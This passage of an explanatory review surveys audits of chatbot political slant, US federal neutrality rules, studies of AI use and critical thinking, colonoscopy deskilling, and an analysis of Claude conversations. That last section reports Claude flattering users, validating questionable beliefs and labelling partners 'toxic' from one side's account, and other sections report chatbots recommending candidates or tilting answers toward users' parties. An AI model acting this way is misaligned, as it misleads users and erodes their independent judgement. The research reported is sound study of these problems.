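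Buyl and colleagues scored open answers without telling the model that they were studying its opinions. They first asked it to describe a political figure, for example with "Tell me about Edward Snowden" (he leaked secret files on American surveillance). In a new conversation, they showed the same model its description and asked what the writer probably thought of Snowden, from very negative to very positive. They did this for 3,991 people with 19 models, in up to six languages.

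The descriptions varied with the model's origin and the language of the question. American models answering in English described Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists more favourably than Chinese models answering in Chinese did. The Chinese models mostly described Soviet, North Korean, Russian and Chinese leaders more favourably. Among American models, Google's Gemini was more favourable to people associated with equality and sustainability, and xAI's Grok to people associated with national sovereignty and economic self-reliance.

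Buyl and colleagues conclude that models reflect their creators' ideology, but they did not measure the creators' views or try to identify what caused the differences. A Chinese company might have chosen its model's slant, or the model might have absorbed it from Chinese text. Language alone can't explain all the differences, since models from different regions also differed when they answered in the same language, but those differences could still come from the texts each company chose for training. Each model also rated its own descriptions, so a model slanted toward a politician might have rated its praise of that politician as neutral.

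These two studies seem to disagree about Google and xAI. In Westwood and colleagues' study, users found Google's models the least slanted and xAI's the second most left-leaning, after OpenAI's. In Buyl and colleagues' study, Gemini was the most progressive of the American models and Grok the least.

Both can be right, because the studies used different versions of the models, and a model may write progressive biographies but cautious answers on policy. Buyl and colleagues also compared models only with one another and refused to define a neutral point, so Grok could be to the right of Gemini in their results and still be to the left of the average American. A headline that calls one chatbot "the most biased" is therefore hard to interpret unless the reader knows the study's method.

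### The same questions in 160 people's accounts

Auditors usually send questions to a model through a programming interface, with no record of earlier conversations, but the chatbots people use often draw on information from past chats. The Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026) describes an audit by Princeton University researchers that took this difference into account. From 31 October to 3 November 2026, just before the US midterm elections, they recruited 160 ChatGPT users in five states with competitive Senate races.

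Each participant installed a browser extension that submitted political questions to ChatGPT through their own account. It submitted each question twice with memory on and twice with memory off. The questions covered the candidates' positions, the Trump administration, local election news and how to vote. Two AI models, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1, rated each answer from −3 (favours the Democratic side) to +3 (favours the Republican side) without being told whether memory was on.

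The researchers asked each question twice because ChatGPT's answers vary even with memory off. If two answers with memory off differ by 0.8 points on average, for example, and an answer with memory on differs from one with memory off by 0.9, memory accounts for only the extra 0.1. The researchers found an extra difference of 0.12 standard deviations, or about 0.1 points on the seven-point scale.

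Memory also moved answers very slightly towards the user's own party. The shift averaged 0.10 standard deviations, or about 0.08 points, which is equivalent to one answer in 12 moving by a single point and the rest staying the same. If Democrats and Republicans each got this shift, memory would put their answers about 0.2 standard deviations apart.

A small average can include a few large changes. One Democrat in Michigan, who cared most about protecting democracy, asked how to vote in the Senate race. The answer scored 0 with memory off, but with memory on it recommended the Democratic candidate and scored −3. In another example, memory made the answer more balanced. A Republican in Ohio who cared most about drug prices got an answer that leaned towards the Democrats (−1.5) with memory off and one that scored 0 with memory on. A shift towards the user's party can therefore make an answer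 more neutral if it originally leaned towards the other party.

The judges found that ChatGPT told people outright how to vote in only 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice, both with memory on. The researchers found no substantial differences in sources or tone, so the slant seems to have come from what the answers emphasised. A user would struggle to notice that without comparing their answer with one from someone else's account.

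Other testers have received less reserved answers from chatbots. McQue (2026), in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, reports that chatbots were recommending candidates. The findings may differ partly because testers count different things as a recommendation. An answer can list one candidate first and describe her most warmly without saying "vote for her".

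Comparing two settings reduces the risk of bias from using AI models to judge AI answers. If a judge rates every answer half a point too far to the left, the error is the same in both settings and disappears when the researchers subtract one setting's rating from the other's. The same error would matter a great deal if they were measuring whether ChatGPT leans left overall.

The researchers describe the analysis as preliminary and say the numbers may change. The participants were willing to install an extension that recorded their answers, so they may not be typical users. The audit could also understate personalisation, because a chatbot often has access to a user's name and rough location even with memory off.

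The figure of 0.10 describes a change in the answers, so it can't be compared with the effects in the experiments on slanted assistants, which were changes in readers' opinions. The researchers asked participants about their politics beforehand but did not report whether reading the answers changed anybody's vote.

### Partisan sites among the sources

Memory made no clear difference to which sources ChatGPT cited, but ChatGPT can cite partisan sources to any user. Novaknown's *Election Chatbots Cited Partisan News Sites* (2026) describes an audit published in September 2026 by NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites. NewsGuard's analysts gave seven chatbots election prompts involving six left-leaning and six right-leaning sites that look like local newspapers. The chatbots cited at least one of these sites in 48.2% of the 168 answers, and told the user that a cited site was partisan in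 only one. In 7.7% of the answers, a partisan site was the only source named in the text.

The sites included *The Alaska Independent*, which belongs to American Independent Media, and *The Alaska Navigator*, run by the Republican-aligned group One Nation. Voters could not tell from either name who was behind the site.

ChatGPT cited partisan sites most often, in 17 of its 24 answers (70.8%), and Grok least often, in 7 of 24 (29.2%). Claude (12 of 24, or 50%) and Gemini (10 of 24, or 41.7%) differed by only two answers, which is almost no evidence of which is better.

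The chatbots cited left-leaning sites in 36.3% of answers and right-leaning ones in 11.9%. The progressive networks published much more often during the period, which may explain the gap without any preference for the left. To test for a preference, NewsGuard would need to compare how often the chatbots cited each side with how many relevant articles each side had published.

NewsGuard sells a $4.95-a-month browser extension that shows its source ratings inside ChatGPT and Gemini, so it gains if people worry about chatbots' sources. That is a reason to look closely at how it chose the prompts, though it doesn't make its counts wrong. The prompts involved the partisan sites, so the 48.2% is not an estimate for election questions in general.

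Journalists who have no such product to sell have found similar problems. Bot Mutiny's *ChatGPT Cited Sites Posing as Local News, NPR Finds* (2026) describes a test by the American broadcaster NPR that used questions about competitive House races. In 19 responses, about half the total, ChatGPT cited a network of supposed local news sites that promoted Democrats. One of them, the *Kalamazoo Beacon*, had published 16 stories, all about the same candidate. When asked which candidates in his district cared about affordability, ChatGPT listed him first and cited the *Beacon*. *Websites pretending to be local news are boosting Democratic candidates* (Huo, 2026) reports that Google's products avoided promoting the sites, so a chatbot can search the web without relying on them.

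Sources can also change quickly. Werdmuller (2026), in *Chatbot election answers are dominated by one right-wing dude*, quotes results from tests by *The Washington Post* in which chatbots cited the Ballot Brief, an AI-built election site run by one man. ChatGPT cited it in 22% of its election answers and Microsoft's Copilot in 75%. Claude used established voter guides from nonprofit groups in the first round of tests but often linked to the Ballot Brief in the second.

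Citation counts don't measure slant, because a chatbot can accurately report a candidate's position on taxes from a partisan site or write a one-sided answer from respectable newspapers. Citation audits are better evidence of hidden interests than of slant, and readers can't allow for interests they don't know about. But NewsGuard measured only what the answers cited, not whether any voter believed them.

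Some auditors use expert panels to judge accuracy, bias and sources together. In a study by the company Forum AI, four chatbots answered more than 3,100 questions. Their answers about elections failed on at least one of the three counts 90% of the time, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026). Nearly 36% contained a factual error, so most of the failures must have involved bias or sources instead. But the 90% figure doesn't measure how slanted the answers were, because it counts a strong partisan lean and a single poor source equally as failures.

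### Advice on religion and judgements about people

Auditors can avoid defining a neutral answer if they compare two answers that ought to match. Israelsen, Carty and colleagues (2026) did this with religious conversion in *When AI Takes Sides on Questions of Faith*. Posing as a lifelong member of one religion who felt drawn to another, they asked each model for its thoughts, then swapped the two religions and asked again. They tested 20 models on all 182 ordered pairs of 14 religious identities, which included atheist and agnostic.

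GPT-5.4 scored each answer from 1 (strongly discourages the change) to 7 (strongly encourages it). For each religion, the researchers calculated J, the average score when the user wanted to join it, and L, the average when the user wanted to leave it. They defined a model's asymmetry as

Asymmetry = average of |J − L| over all 14 religions

If a model's answers score 5 for joining Catholicism and 3 for leaving it, Catholicism contributes 2. The measure defines neutrality as consistency, so a model scores zero if it encourages every change equally or discourages every change equally, even if it is pushy.

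All 20 models treated changes of faith asymmetrically, though none actively urged people to convert. On average, they favoured the Catholic, Bahá'í and Sikh religions, encouraging people to join and discouraging them from leaving. They were least favourable to atheists, agnostics and Jehovah's Witnesses. Grok 4.20 had the strongest asymmetry. It called one change of faith "brave" but advised against rushing into another.

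Random variation alone would push this measure above zero, because absolute values can't cancel out. The better evidence is that the pattern persisted when the researchers repeated the trials and reworded the question. They also compared the AI judge's scores with those of six people on 28 answers. The AI judge was within one point of the human consensus in 88% of comparisons.

Israelsen and colleagues do not call the asymmetries bias. Some religions don't accept new members, for instance, so a chatbot may have good reason to be less encouraging about joining them. Leaving can also have worse consequences in some religions than in others. Testing for symmetry helps find possible bias, but someone still has to decide which differences are justified.

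Auditors can test judgements about people in the same way, by changing only one personal detail. The Hebrew University's *The Hidden Logic Behind AI’s Judgments of People* (2026) describes a study by Valeria Lerman and Yaniv Dover with more than 43,000 simulated decisions and about 1,000 human participants. The decisions included how much to lend a small business owner, whether to trust a babysitter and how much to donate to a charity's founder.

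Like people, the models favoured those who seemed competent, honest and kind. They also treated otherwise identical people differently depending on age, religion and gender. Older people often did better, though sometimes worse. Religion especially affected the amounts of money, and gender mattered for some models in some situations. Dover says the models' biases were sometimes stronger and more systematic than people's.

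A systematic bias is easier for an auditor to find, but it could also do more harm. An applicant rejected by one prejudiced loan officer can try another with different prejudices, but if ten banks use the same model, the applicant may face the same bias at each of them. In simulated decisions, Lerman and Dover found that different models often gave different judgments of the same person, so this risk depends on how many models lenders use.

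### Answers that understate disagreement

Most of these methods look for a lean to one side, so they can miss a chatbot that gets the average opinion right but makes people seem to agree with each other more than they do. Suppose five philosophers fully accept a claim (100%) and five fully reject it (0%). Their average agreement is 50%, the same as for ten philosophers who are all unsure. A reader told that "philosophers are cautious about this claim" would badly misunderstand the divided group.

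*Can Machines Philosophize?* (2025) compared the views of physicists and philosophers of science on 30 statements with those of populations simulated by a language model. For the philosophers, the simulated and human mean responses differed by an average of only 8.9%. But human opinions were consistently, though only mildly, more spread out, with standard deviations an average of 12.2% larger for philosophers and 14.7% larger for physicists.

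Shao (2026) found a bigger gap in *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task*. The task was a Wason puzzle, in which people choose which cards to turn over to test a rule. Shao matched each of 100 human groups with a group of AI agents, giving every agent one participant's initial answer. After discussion, the AI groups reached full consensus more often than the human groups, by 34 to 44 percentage points in the two fairest comparisons. Consensus in the AI groups was not a sign of accuracy.

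The gap arose partly because about a fifth of the human participants never posted, while the AI agents almost always did. The gap remained when Shao accounted for this.

Neither study tested how chatbots answer ordinary questions. A model might simulate philosophers as too moderate and still list the main camps correctly when asked what philosophers disagree about. An audit could test this by asking chatbots what share of philosophers hold each view and comparing the replies with a survey of philosophers. False consensus may matter as much as slant to a user who treats an AI answer as the state of the debate, because the user then has no reason to look for other views.

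### Developers' own scores

Developers also audit their models. Since February 2025, Anthropic has reported political bias tests that give its models pairs of opposing requests on the same topic. For example, one prompt might ask for an essay in favour of required admission tests and the other for an essay against them. If the first produces three full paragraphs and the second a few bullet points, the model is not even-handed. Graders also check whether the answers acknowledge opposing views and whether the model refuses to help.

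Anthropic used 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics and had AI models grade the answers, according to eWeek's *Anthropic: How to Spot AI Bias*. Fortune (2025) reports the even-handedness scores published that November.

| Model | Developer | Even-handedness |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google | 97% |
| Grok 4 | xAI | 96% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Anthropic | 94% |
| GPT-5 | OpenAI | 89% |
| Llama 4 | Meta | 66% |

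Anthropic ranked two competitors above its own model, which is some evidence that it did not design the test to win. The small gaps between the top models probably mean little, partly because the scores depend on the grader. *Political Even-handedness Evaluation V1* (Shen, Appel and colleagues, 2025) reports that two Claude models agreed almost perfectly as graders of even-handedness (a correlation above 0.99), while Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 agreed less closely (0.86). Models from one company may make the same errors, so agreement between them is weak evidence that either is right. All the models in the table are more than a year old, and developers have since released newer ones.

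Paired prompts test whether a chatbot helps both sides of an issue equally well. But a chatbot could write equally good essays for and against requiring admission tests and still lean towards test-optional policies when a user who hasn't picked a side asks, "Should universities require admission tests?" This may be one reason Grok 4 scored 96% on the paired prompts, although users in Westwood and colleagues' study had found earlier xAI models left-leaning.

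### Federal rules and the dispute over "neutral"

The US government has made neutrality a condition of its contracts for language models. OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), a memo from the White House budget office, implements an order President Trump signed in July 2025 by requiring these contracts to include two principles. "Truth-seeking" calls for accuracy, objectivity and openness about uncertainty, and "ideological neutrality" calls for nonpartisan tools that "do not manipulate responses in favor of ideological dogmas".

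OMB's memo requires agencies to ask sellers for basic documents about the model and a way for users to report biased answers. Agencies may also ask for the results of bias tests, such as the paired prompts on political topics that OMB suggests. If a seller refuses to correct a violation, the agency can end the contract. The memo doesn't apply to national security systems, though OMB encourages agencies to follow it there. It expires in December 2027 unless OMB extends it. The memo covers only what the government buys, but to comply, developers might change the models they sell to everyone.

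The two principles can conflict. Most academic economists reject the claim that tax cuts pay for themselves. A chatbot that reports this is accurate, but a politician who campaigns on the claim may call the answer partisan.

The neutrality principle also bars developers from *intentionally* building in partisan judgements, unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. Slant that comes from web sources or from the tastes of the people who rated answers may be unintentional, so a chatbot could lean heavily in an audit without its developer having broken that part of the rule. Auditors can't tell what the developer intended by measuring the slant in the answers.

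The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for other agencies, has been writing its own contract terms. Its June 2026 draft required contractors to ensure that models are "developed and monitored" under the unbiased AI principles, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback*. The privacy group EPIC (2026) and three other organisations asked the GSA to remove this requirement. They objected that the draft left "objectivity" and "historical accuracy" undefined but let the government judge compliance by its own benchmarks, so an administration could press developers to favour its politics. Will (2026), in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*, reports that companies including Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia also had serious problems with the draft.

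In October, the GSA issued new contract terms that took effect on the 19th and included some changes industry groups had requested, according to Robles (2026) in *GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition rules*. The Pentagon issued guidance for its own purchases the same month, Harper (2026) reports in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*.

A government that wanted to test chatbots for neutrality would have to choose one of the definitions auditors use, and a slanted chatbot could pass a test based on any of them.

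| Method | What counts as neutral | How a slanted chatbot could pass |
|---|---|---|
| Political questionnaire | The middle of the quiz's scale | Choose moderate options but write one-sided essays |
| Ratings by users of both parties | Users see no lean | Leave out arguments that users don't know |
| Paired prompts | Equal help for opposing requests | Lean only when the user hasn't picked a side |
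| Reversed conversions | Equal encouragement in both directions | Treat religions equally but lean on politics |
| Memory on and off | The same answer for every user | Lean the same way for everybody |

Buyl and colleagues draw on the political theorist Chantal Mouffe, who argues that democracy needs open competition between opposing views and that neutrality is an illusion. They want regulators to make developers disclose the choices that shape a model's political slant, and to prevent a few models from dominating. This would avoid an official definition of neutrality, but it seems to require a lot of effort from users. Someone with a quick question about admission tests is unlikely to read a disclosure first, and if every available chatbot leans the same way, having several to choose from won't help much.

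Hall, in *AI's Political Architecture*, points out that technology executives decide the matter for now, because nobody has adequate tools to define and measure ideological bias. Hall told Harrison that neutral answers can favour the status quo, and that companies could instead offer models with different politics so that no single one dictates values to everyone. Hall also worries that people would then hear only what they already believe. That worry seems justified, since most participants in He and colleagues' fact-checking experiment chose the chatbot on their own side when given a choice.

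## Surveys, usage records and clinical data

Surveys, medical records and chatbot logs cover weeks or months of ordinary work, so they can reveal habits that form too slowly for most experiments to detect. But outside experiments, people usually choose how much to use AI, which makes causes harder to establish.

### Gerlich's survey

Many of the headlines about AI and critical thinking are based on *AI Tools in Society* (Gerlich, 2025), a survey of 666 people recruited through social media in the United Kingdom. Those who reported using AI more had lower critical-thinking scores, and younger people tended to use AI more and score lower.

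Gerlich measured AI use by asking people how often they used AI tools ("e.g., virtual assistants, recommendation algorithms"), how much they relied on AI for decisions and how much they trusted it. This covers much more than chatbots, since recommendation algorithms also suggest films and products.

The paper says its critical-thinking questions draw on the Halpern Critical Thinking Assessment, a 50-item test in which people evaluate arguments and design experiments. But the printed questionnaire has only eight self-ratings, such as how often people compare information from several sources. Someone who claims to always do this gets the top mark whether or not they do.

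Four of the eight questions are also about how people treat information from AI, for example whether they question its assumptions. People who trust AI will score low on these almost by definition, even if they read newspapers critically. Part of the correlation may therefore come from asking about trust in AI twice, in different words.

The paper gives two figures for the main correlation, −0.49 in one table and −0.68 in another, and doesn't explain the difference. The first would mean that AI use accounts for about 24% of the variation in scores, and the second about 46%. The text also gives −0.494 as the correlation with a single question about evaluating sources, so −0.49 may not be the correlation with the whole score.

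In September 2025, the journal published Gerlich's *Correction* because one table had been a copy of another. Gerlich said the conclusions were unaffected. However, the new table's figures for education and "deep thinking activities" (a single question about reading, puzzles and debates) match the older table's figures for education and critical-thinking scores. Two different measures would hardly ever produce identical results, so one table is probably mislabeled. Gerlich also cites the older table as evidence that critical thinking falls as AI use rises, but that table has no row for AI use.

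Almost half of the participants had doctorates, so they were far from typical of the British public. The survey gives some evidence that people who say they use AI a lot also say they check information less. It can't show how well heavy or light users reason, and Gerlich acknowledges that it relies on self-reports. Gerlich called for experiments that vary AI use, and has since run one on how people prompt AI.

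### Office workers and students

In *Study Finds That People Who Entrust Tasks to AI Are Losing Critical Thinking Skills*, Al-Sibai (2025) reports on a survey of 319 knowledge workers, from social workers to programmers, by Hao-Ping Lee and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University and Microsoft. Each worker gave three examples of using AI at work and said how much critical thinking they had done. Across more than 900 examples, people reported less critical thinking when they trusted the AI more.

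The workers also described a shift from doing tasks to overseeing them. A university officer who once wrote reports on admission tests might now ask a chatbot for a draft and check its statistics. Checking can take thought, but it gives the officer less practice in deciding what the report should argue. Lee and colleagues found that critical engagement could be especially low in routine or low-stakes tasks.

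The headline about "losing" skills goes beyond this evidence, because Lee and colleagues asked people how much they had thought during a task, not whether they could still think well without AI. Someone who barely checks a routine email may still examine a contract as carefully as they did before using AI.

In *Thinking Less, Trusting More*, Choudhuri, Sanchez and colleagues (2026) looked for lasting habits by surveying 299 science and engineering students at five North American universities between April and June 2025. They asked the students about their trust in AI, their use of it and how they approached coursework. The coursework questions covered reflection (noticing gaps in one's own understanding), the need to understand why something works, and critical thinking.

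The researchers fitted a statistical model in which trust leads to use, and use leads to lower engagement. Each number below is the predicted change in the second measure, in standard deviations, when the first rises by one standard deviation.

| Link in the model | Predicted change |
|---|---|
| Trust to AI use | +0.64 |
| AI use to reflection | −0.66 |
| AI use to critical thinking | −0.41 |
| AI use to need for understanding | −0.21 |

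We can estimate how trust relates to reflection through use by multiplying the two links: 0.64 × −0.66 = −0.42. We would therefore expect a student whose trust is one standard deviation above average to score about 0.42 standard deviations lower on reflection.

Students who enjoyed technology, tolerated risk and felt confident with computers tended to use AI more, and so were more prone to low engagement. Experience with AI did not seem to protect them. This suggests that students who are good with technology may also need help, though the researchers did not test anyone's reasoning.

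Choudhuri and colleagues used established questionnaires and checked that each set of questions measured something distinct, so their measures are better than Gerlich's. But they surveyed each student only once. They acknowledge that they can report associations but not causes, so the survey can't confirm the cycle of growing reliance they propose.

### Rival explanations for the correlations

People who reason less well, or enjoy reasoning less, may use AI more. This is plausible, since such people were also more likely to follow wrong advice in Shaw and Nave's puzzle experiments. A survey taken at one time can't distinguish this explanation from harm caused by AI, but randomised tests of unaided performance can.

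A third factor might also affect both AI use and critical thinking. In Gerlich's data, people with more education used AI less (a correlation of −0.34) and scored higher on critical thinking (+0.34). If education were the only link between AI use and critical thinking, we would expect a correlation between them of −0.34 × 0.34, or about −0.12. The reported correlation is −0.49, and adjusting for education leaves about −0.42. Education therefore explains only a small part of the correlation, but age, occupation and interest in ideas could explain more of it.

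Differences between tasks may matter most in Lee and colleagues' survey. Suppose a worker uses AI to shorten an email, which takes little thought, and to compare two pension plans, which takes a lot. If they trust the AI only with the email, trust and critical thinking will be negatively correlated even if trusting the AI has no effect on how hard they think. Researchers can adjust for the type of task, but two tasks of the same type can still differ greatly in difficulty.

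People may also misreport their thinking, just as they misjudged their AI literacy in the studies Verí pooled. Random errors would usually weaken a correlation. But people who like to see themselves as independent thinkers may understate their AI use and overstate how often they check sources, which would create a negative correlation even if they behave the same as everyone else.

Scoring people on reasoning problems avoids this last difficulty. Bari, Islam and colleagues did this in *Critical Thinking in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (April 2026), but with only 22 people, most of them students. Participants answered questions about their AI use, then attempted seven reasoning problems, including the bat-and-ball puzzle. The average score was 68%.

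People who agreed more strongly that AI had reduced their patience with problems tended to score lower (a correlation of −0.36). With 22 people, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.68 to +0.07, so the correlation could easily be due to chance. The researchers would have needed nearly 60 people for an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of that size. Participants also judged their own loss of patience, and someone who finds puzzles hard may blame AI for impatience they always had.

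Bari and colleagues also sorted the 22 people into three types of user, and the "over-reliant" type had the lowest average score. Groups this small can differ a lot by chance, and the researchers call the types tentative. Their design would be much more useful with several hundred people, logs of actual AI use and a repeat of the reasoning test a year later.

### Doctors before and after AI

Medical records can show how people with an established skill perform without AI after months of using it. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera, partly to find and remove adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In late 2021, the centres introduced an AI system that marks suspicious areas on the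 screen.

Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the following three months, when the system was on some days and off on others. They left out the first 100 procedures at each centre after AI arrived, to allow time for doctors to get used to it.

| Period | Colonoscopies | Share in which doctors found an adenoma |
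|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 795 | 28.4% |
| After AI arrived, system off | 648 | 22.4% |
| After AI arrived, system on | 734 | 25.3% |

The rate at which doctors detected adenomas without AI fell by six percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). If the patients were otherwise alike, doctors missed adenomas in about one more patient in every 17. The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex.

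But the two periods differed in other ways. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme in January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. They did 1,382 colonoscopies in the second period, compared with 795 in the first. The later patients may have had fewer adenomas, or busier doctors may have looked less carefully. The researchers had no data on how long each examination took, so they couldn't check the second possibility.

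The AI-assisted colonoscopies are also a reason for caution. Budzyń and colleagues cite an analysis of 20 trials in which AI raised the detection rate by about eight points. If the doctors and patients had stayed the same, we would expect doctors using AI to find adenomas in about 36% of patients, but they found them in only 25.3%. The doctors may have become less vigilant even when using AI, or there may have been fewer adenomas to find. Budzyń and colleagues suggest another explanation, that the trials exaggerated AI's benefit because the doctors in them had also become worse at working without it.

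Some of the fall may have been due to chance. The two centres with the highest detection rates beforehand had the largest falls, which often happens when an ordinary period follows an unusually good one. Doctors found about as many advanced adenomas per colonoscopy in both periods, so the study doesn't show that they missed more of the most dangerous growths.

Even if AI caused the fall, the doctors may not have lost any skill. They had an average of almost 28 years' experience, and three months seems too short to lose skills built up over that time. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors who are used to AI become less motivated and focused without it. In a letter about the study, Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) call the change "skill reallocation", meaning that doctors may watch less closely for growths but pay more attention to other parts of the examination. They recommend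 regular practice with the AI off. Budzyń and colleagues replied that their study was designed only to generate hypotheses.

### Later colonoscopy studies

A longer study in Japan did not find the same decline. Okumura and colleagues followed 53 doctors through 4,712 colonoscopies over three years, according to *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026). Doctors who had found adenomas in at least 25% of patients beforehand continued to improve in procedures without AI. Those who started below 25% showed no clear change.

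The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* (2025) calls this the first robust evidence that long-term AI use doesn't deskill doctors, but notes that the study took place at one centre and that the research team included developers of the AI system. The doctors were not beginners, so the study provides little evidence about trainees, who might never develop the skill.

The letter *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy reduces the detection* (2026) reads the Japanese results less favourably. It points out that doctors working without AI found more large adenomas and more than twice the rate of invasive cancer, and suggests that AI may distract doctors with trivial growths. This is possible, but the researchers did not assign patients to AI at random, and cancers are often large and hard to miss. Although the researchers tried to match the groups,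 patients with more serious disease may have been more likely to have a colonoscopy without AI.

Researchers can reduce the influence of tiny polyps by counting only larger ones. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* uses the share of colonoscopies in which doctors find a polyp at least 5 mm across, a measure from Norway's national registry.

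The evidence is mixed. *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer*, a review, describes the studies as inconsistent and cites a prospective trial that found neither improvement nor deskilling. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, found direct evidence on doctors' skills after exposure to AI only in the Polish study, and lists changes over time, in patients and in season as other possible explanations for that study's result. The Polish result justifies testing doctors without AI from time to time, but it is weak evidence that AI makes experienced people worse at their jobs. It is even weaker evidence about chatbots, because spotting a growth on a screen is very different from judging an argument.

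### Giving up judgement in real conversations

Chatbot logs record what people typed, so researchers don't have to rely on users' memories. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. Two of the four researchers worked at Anthropic, which makes Claude. The team looked for "disempowerment potential", meaning signs that a conversation could distort a user's beliefs or lead the user to hand over value judgements or personal decisions.

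Claude Haiku 4.5 first filtered out conversations with little relevance, such as purely technical ones. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated each remaining conversation on three scales, using the ratings none, mild, moderate or severe.

| What might be distorted | Example of moderate | Example of severe | Share of conversations rated severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs about reality | The AI validates questionable beliefs or gives biased information | The AI confirms a delusion or makes up information | 0.076% |
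| Value judgements | The user regularly asks the AI what is right or wrong | The user systematically hands over moral judgement | Between 0.01% and 0.1% |
| Actions | The user delegates some significant decisions | The user delegates many decisions in different areas of life | Between 0.01% and 0.1% |

Severe cases were rare, but Sharma and colleagues estimate that a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential to distort users' beliefs.

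About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle were rated moderate or severe on at least one of the three scales, compared with about 5% of those about health or about society and culture, and less than 1% of those about software. An overall average can therefore be much lower than the rate among people who ask for personal advice.

In the relationship conversations, users asked questions such as "am I wrong" and "what should I do". Claude sometimes called a partner "toxic" or "narcissistic" after hearing only one side, or wrote complete messages for the user to send. When a conversation risked distorting a user's beliefs, the most common cause was Claude flattering or agreeing with the user, and Claude rarely invented facts outright.

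Most of these conversations show only that harm was possible. The researchers also looked for signs that it had happened, such as a user acting on a false belief or regretting a message Claude had written. They found signs of distorted beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and of regretted or misaligned actions in 0.018%. Both figures are probably underestimates, because users who regret a message may never return to tell Claude, and users with false beliefs may not know they have them.

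We should not put much weight on the exact rates. The researchers report that over 95% of Opus's ratings were within one level of a human's. That is a lenient test on a four-level scale, because a model that rated every conversation "mild" would be within one level of every human rating except "severe". Even a low error rate also matters when cases are this rare. A severe rate of 0.076% is about 1,140 of the 1.5 million conversations. If Opus wrongly gave a severe rating for beliefs to one in 2,000 harmless conversations, about 750 of those 1,140 would be errors.

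The method is also poorly suited to finding hidden political slant. The moderate level for beliefs includes biased information, but a Claude model rated Claude's answers and may overlook a slant it shares. The study doesn't cover most everyday copying of AI answers. If a user asks once whether universities should require admission tests and adopts the answer, the conversation might rate as mild at most, even if the user did no thinking. Sharma and colleagues also don't count loss of skill as disempowerment unless it stops people from seeing the world accurately or acting on their values.

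### How users rated these conversations

Sharma and colleagues also analysed a separate set of more than 500,000 conversations that users had marked with a thumbs up or thumbs down. Those with moderate or severe potential to distort beliefs, value judgements or actions all received a higher share of thumbs up than average.

Ratings were also above average when users showed signs of having adopted false beliefs, but below average when they showed signs of having acted against their values. This makes sense because people can be pleased with a false belief as long as they think it is true, but may regret a message within minutes if it upsets their partner. User ratings are therefore a poor way to detect distorted beliefs.

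This agrees with Cheng and colleagues' finding that people trusted a flattering chatbot more. But the rated conversations don't show that users preferred to give up their judgement. They may have liked the length or warmth of the answers, and they had no more challenging answer to compare them with. Few users rate conversations, and those who do may not be typical.

In the rated conversations, moderate and severe cases became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, especially from about June 2025. New Claude models came out around then, but the increase was gradual. It also occurred within the subjects with the highest rates, so a shift towards more personal subjects can't explain all of it. Users may have become more willing to discuss their problems, or different users may have started leaving ratings. The researchers couldn't separate these explanations because they examined individual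 conversations and didn't follow the same people over time.

Developers could make the problem worse by training models to earn more high ratings. Sharma and colleagues tested this with a preference model, which scores answers during training according to what people are likely to prefer. They wrote 360 prompts that invited Claude to take over the user's judgement, generated 32 answers to each, and used the preference model to select among them. The selected answers were about as likely to take over the user's judgement as answers picked at random.

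## Trials of ways to keep users thinking and reveal bias

Researchers have tried to stop people from copying AI answers by training users, making them do some work before or during the conversation, and changing how the answer looks. For example, a chatbot might ask what the user thinks universities are for before discussing admission tests. To find out whether this helps, researchers need to compare people who used that chatbot with people who used an ordinary one, and test how well both groups reason about a new question without AI. Most trials compare the two groups but don't test them without AI.

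### The Bocconi experiment

*Training novices to think, or giving them LLMs?* (Asirvatham, Betti and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest of these trials, with 1,053 first-year students at Bocconi University in Milan. Each student wrote up to 180 words of advice on how to get more graduates to notice and use the university's merchandise shop. Some could use ChatGPT (GPT-4o), some first received brief training in causal reasoning, some had both, and some had neither.

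The training was a game of 12 questions with lessons and feedback. It taught students to explain why one thing leads to another and to say what would show they were wrong. The other students played a version without lessons or feedback. Master's students then marked the advice from 1 to 5, and the researchers separately analysed the reasoning and ideas in each text.

| Outcome | ChatGPT alone | Training alone | Extra effect of combining them |
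|---|---|---|---|
| Mark (1–5) | +0.86 points | Slightly negative | No clear effect |
| Explains why an idea would work | No clear effect | +0.55 standard deviations | Positive |
| Says when it would fail | No clear effect | +0.85 | About +0.20 |
| Coherent logic | About +0.45 | About +0.15 | About +0.48 |
| Variety of ideas within an answer | Small gain | About +0.5 | Near zero |

Students without ChatGPT or training averaged about 2.1, so 0.86 points is a large gain. The training had a separate benefit that the marks did not capture. Graders tended to give lower marks to answers that explained mechanisms, stated when an idea would fail or differed from what most students wrote. They may have disliked unusual answers, or students who wrote about how an idea could fail may have had too few words left for another idea.

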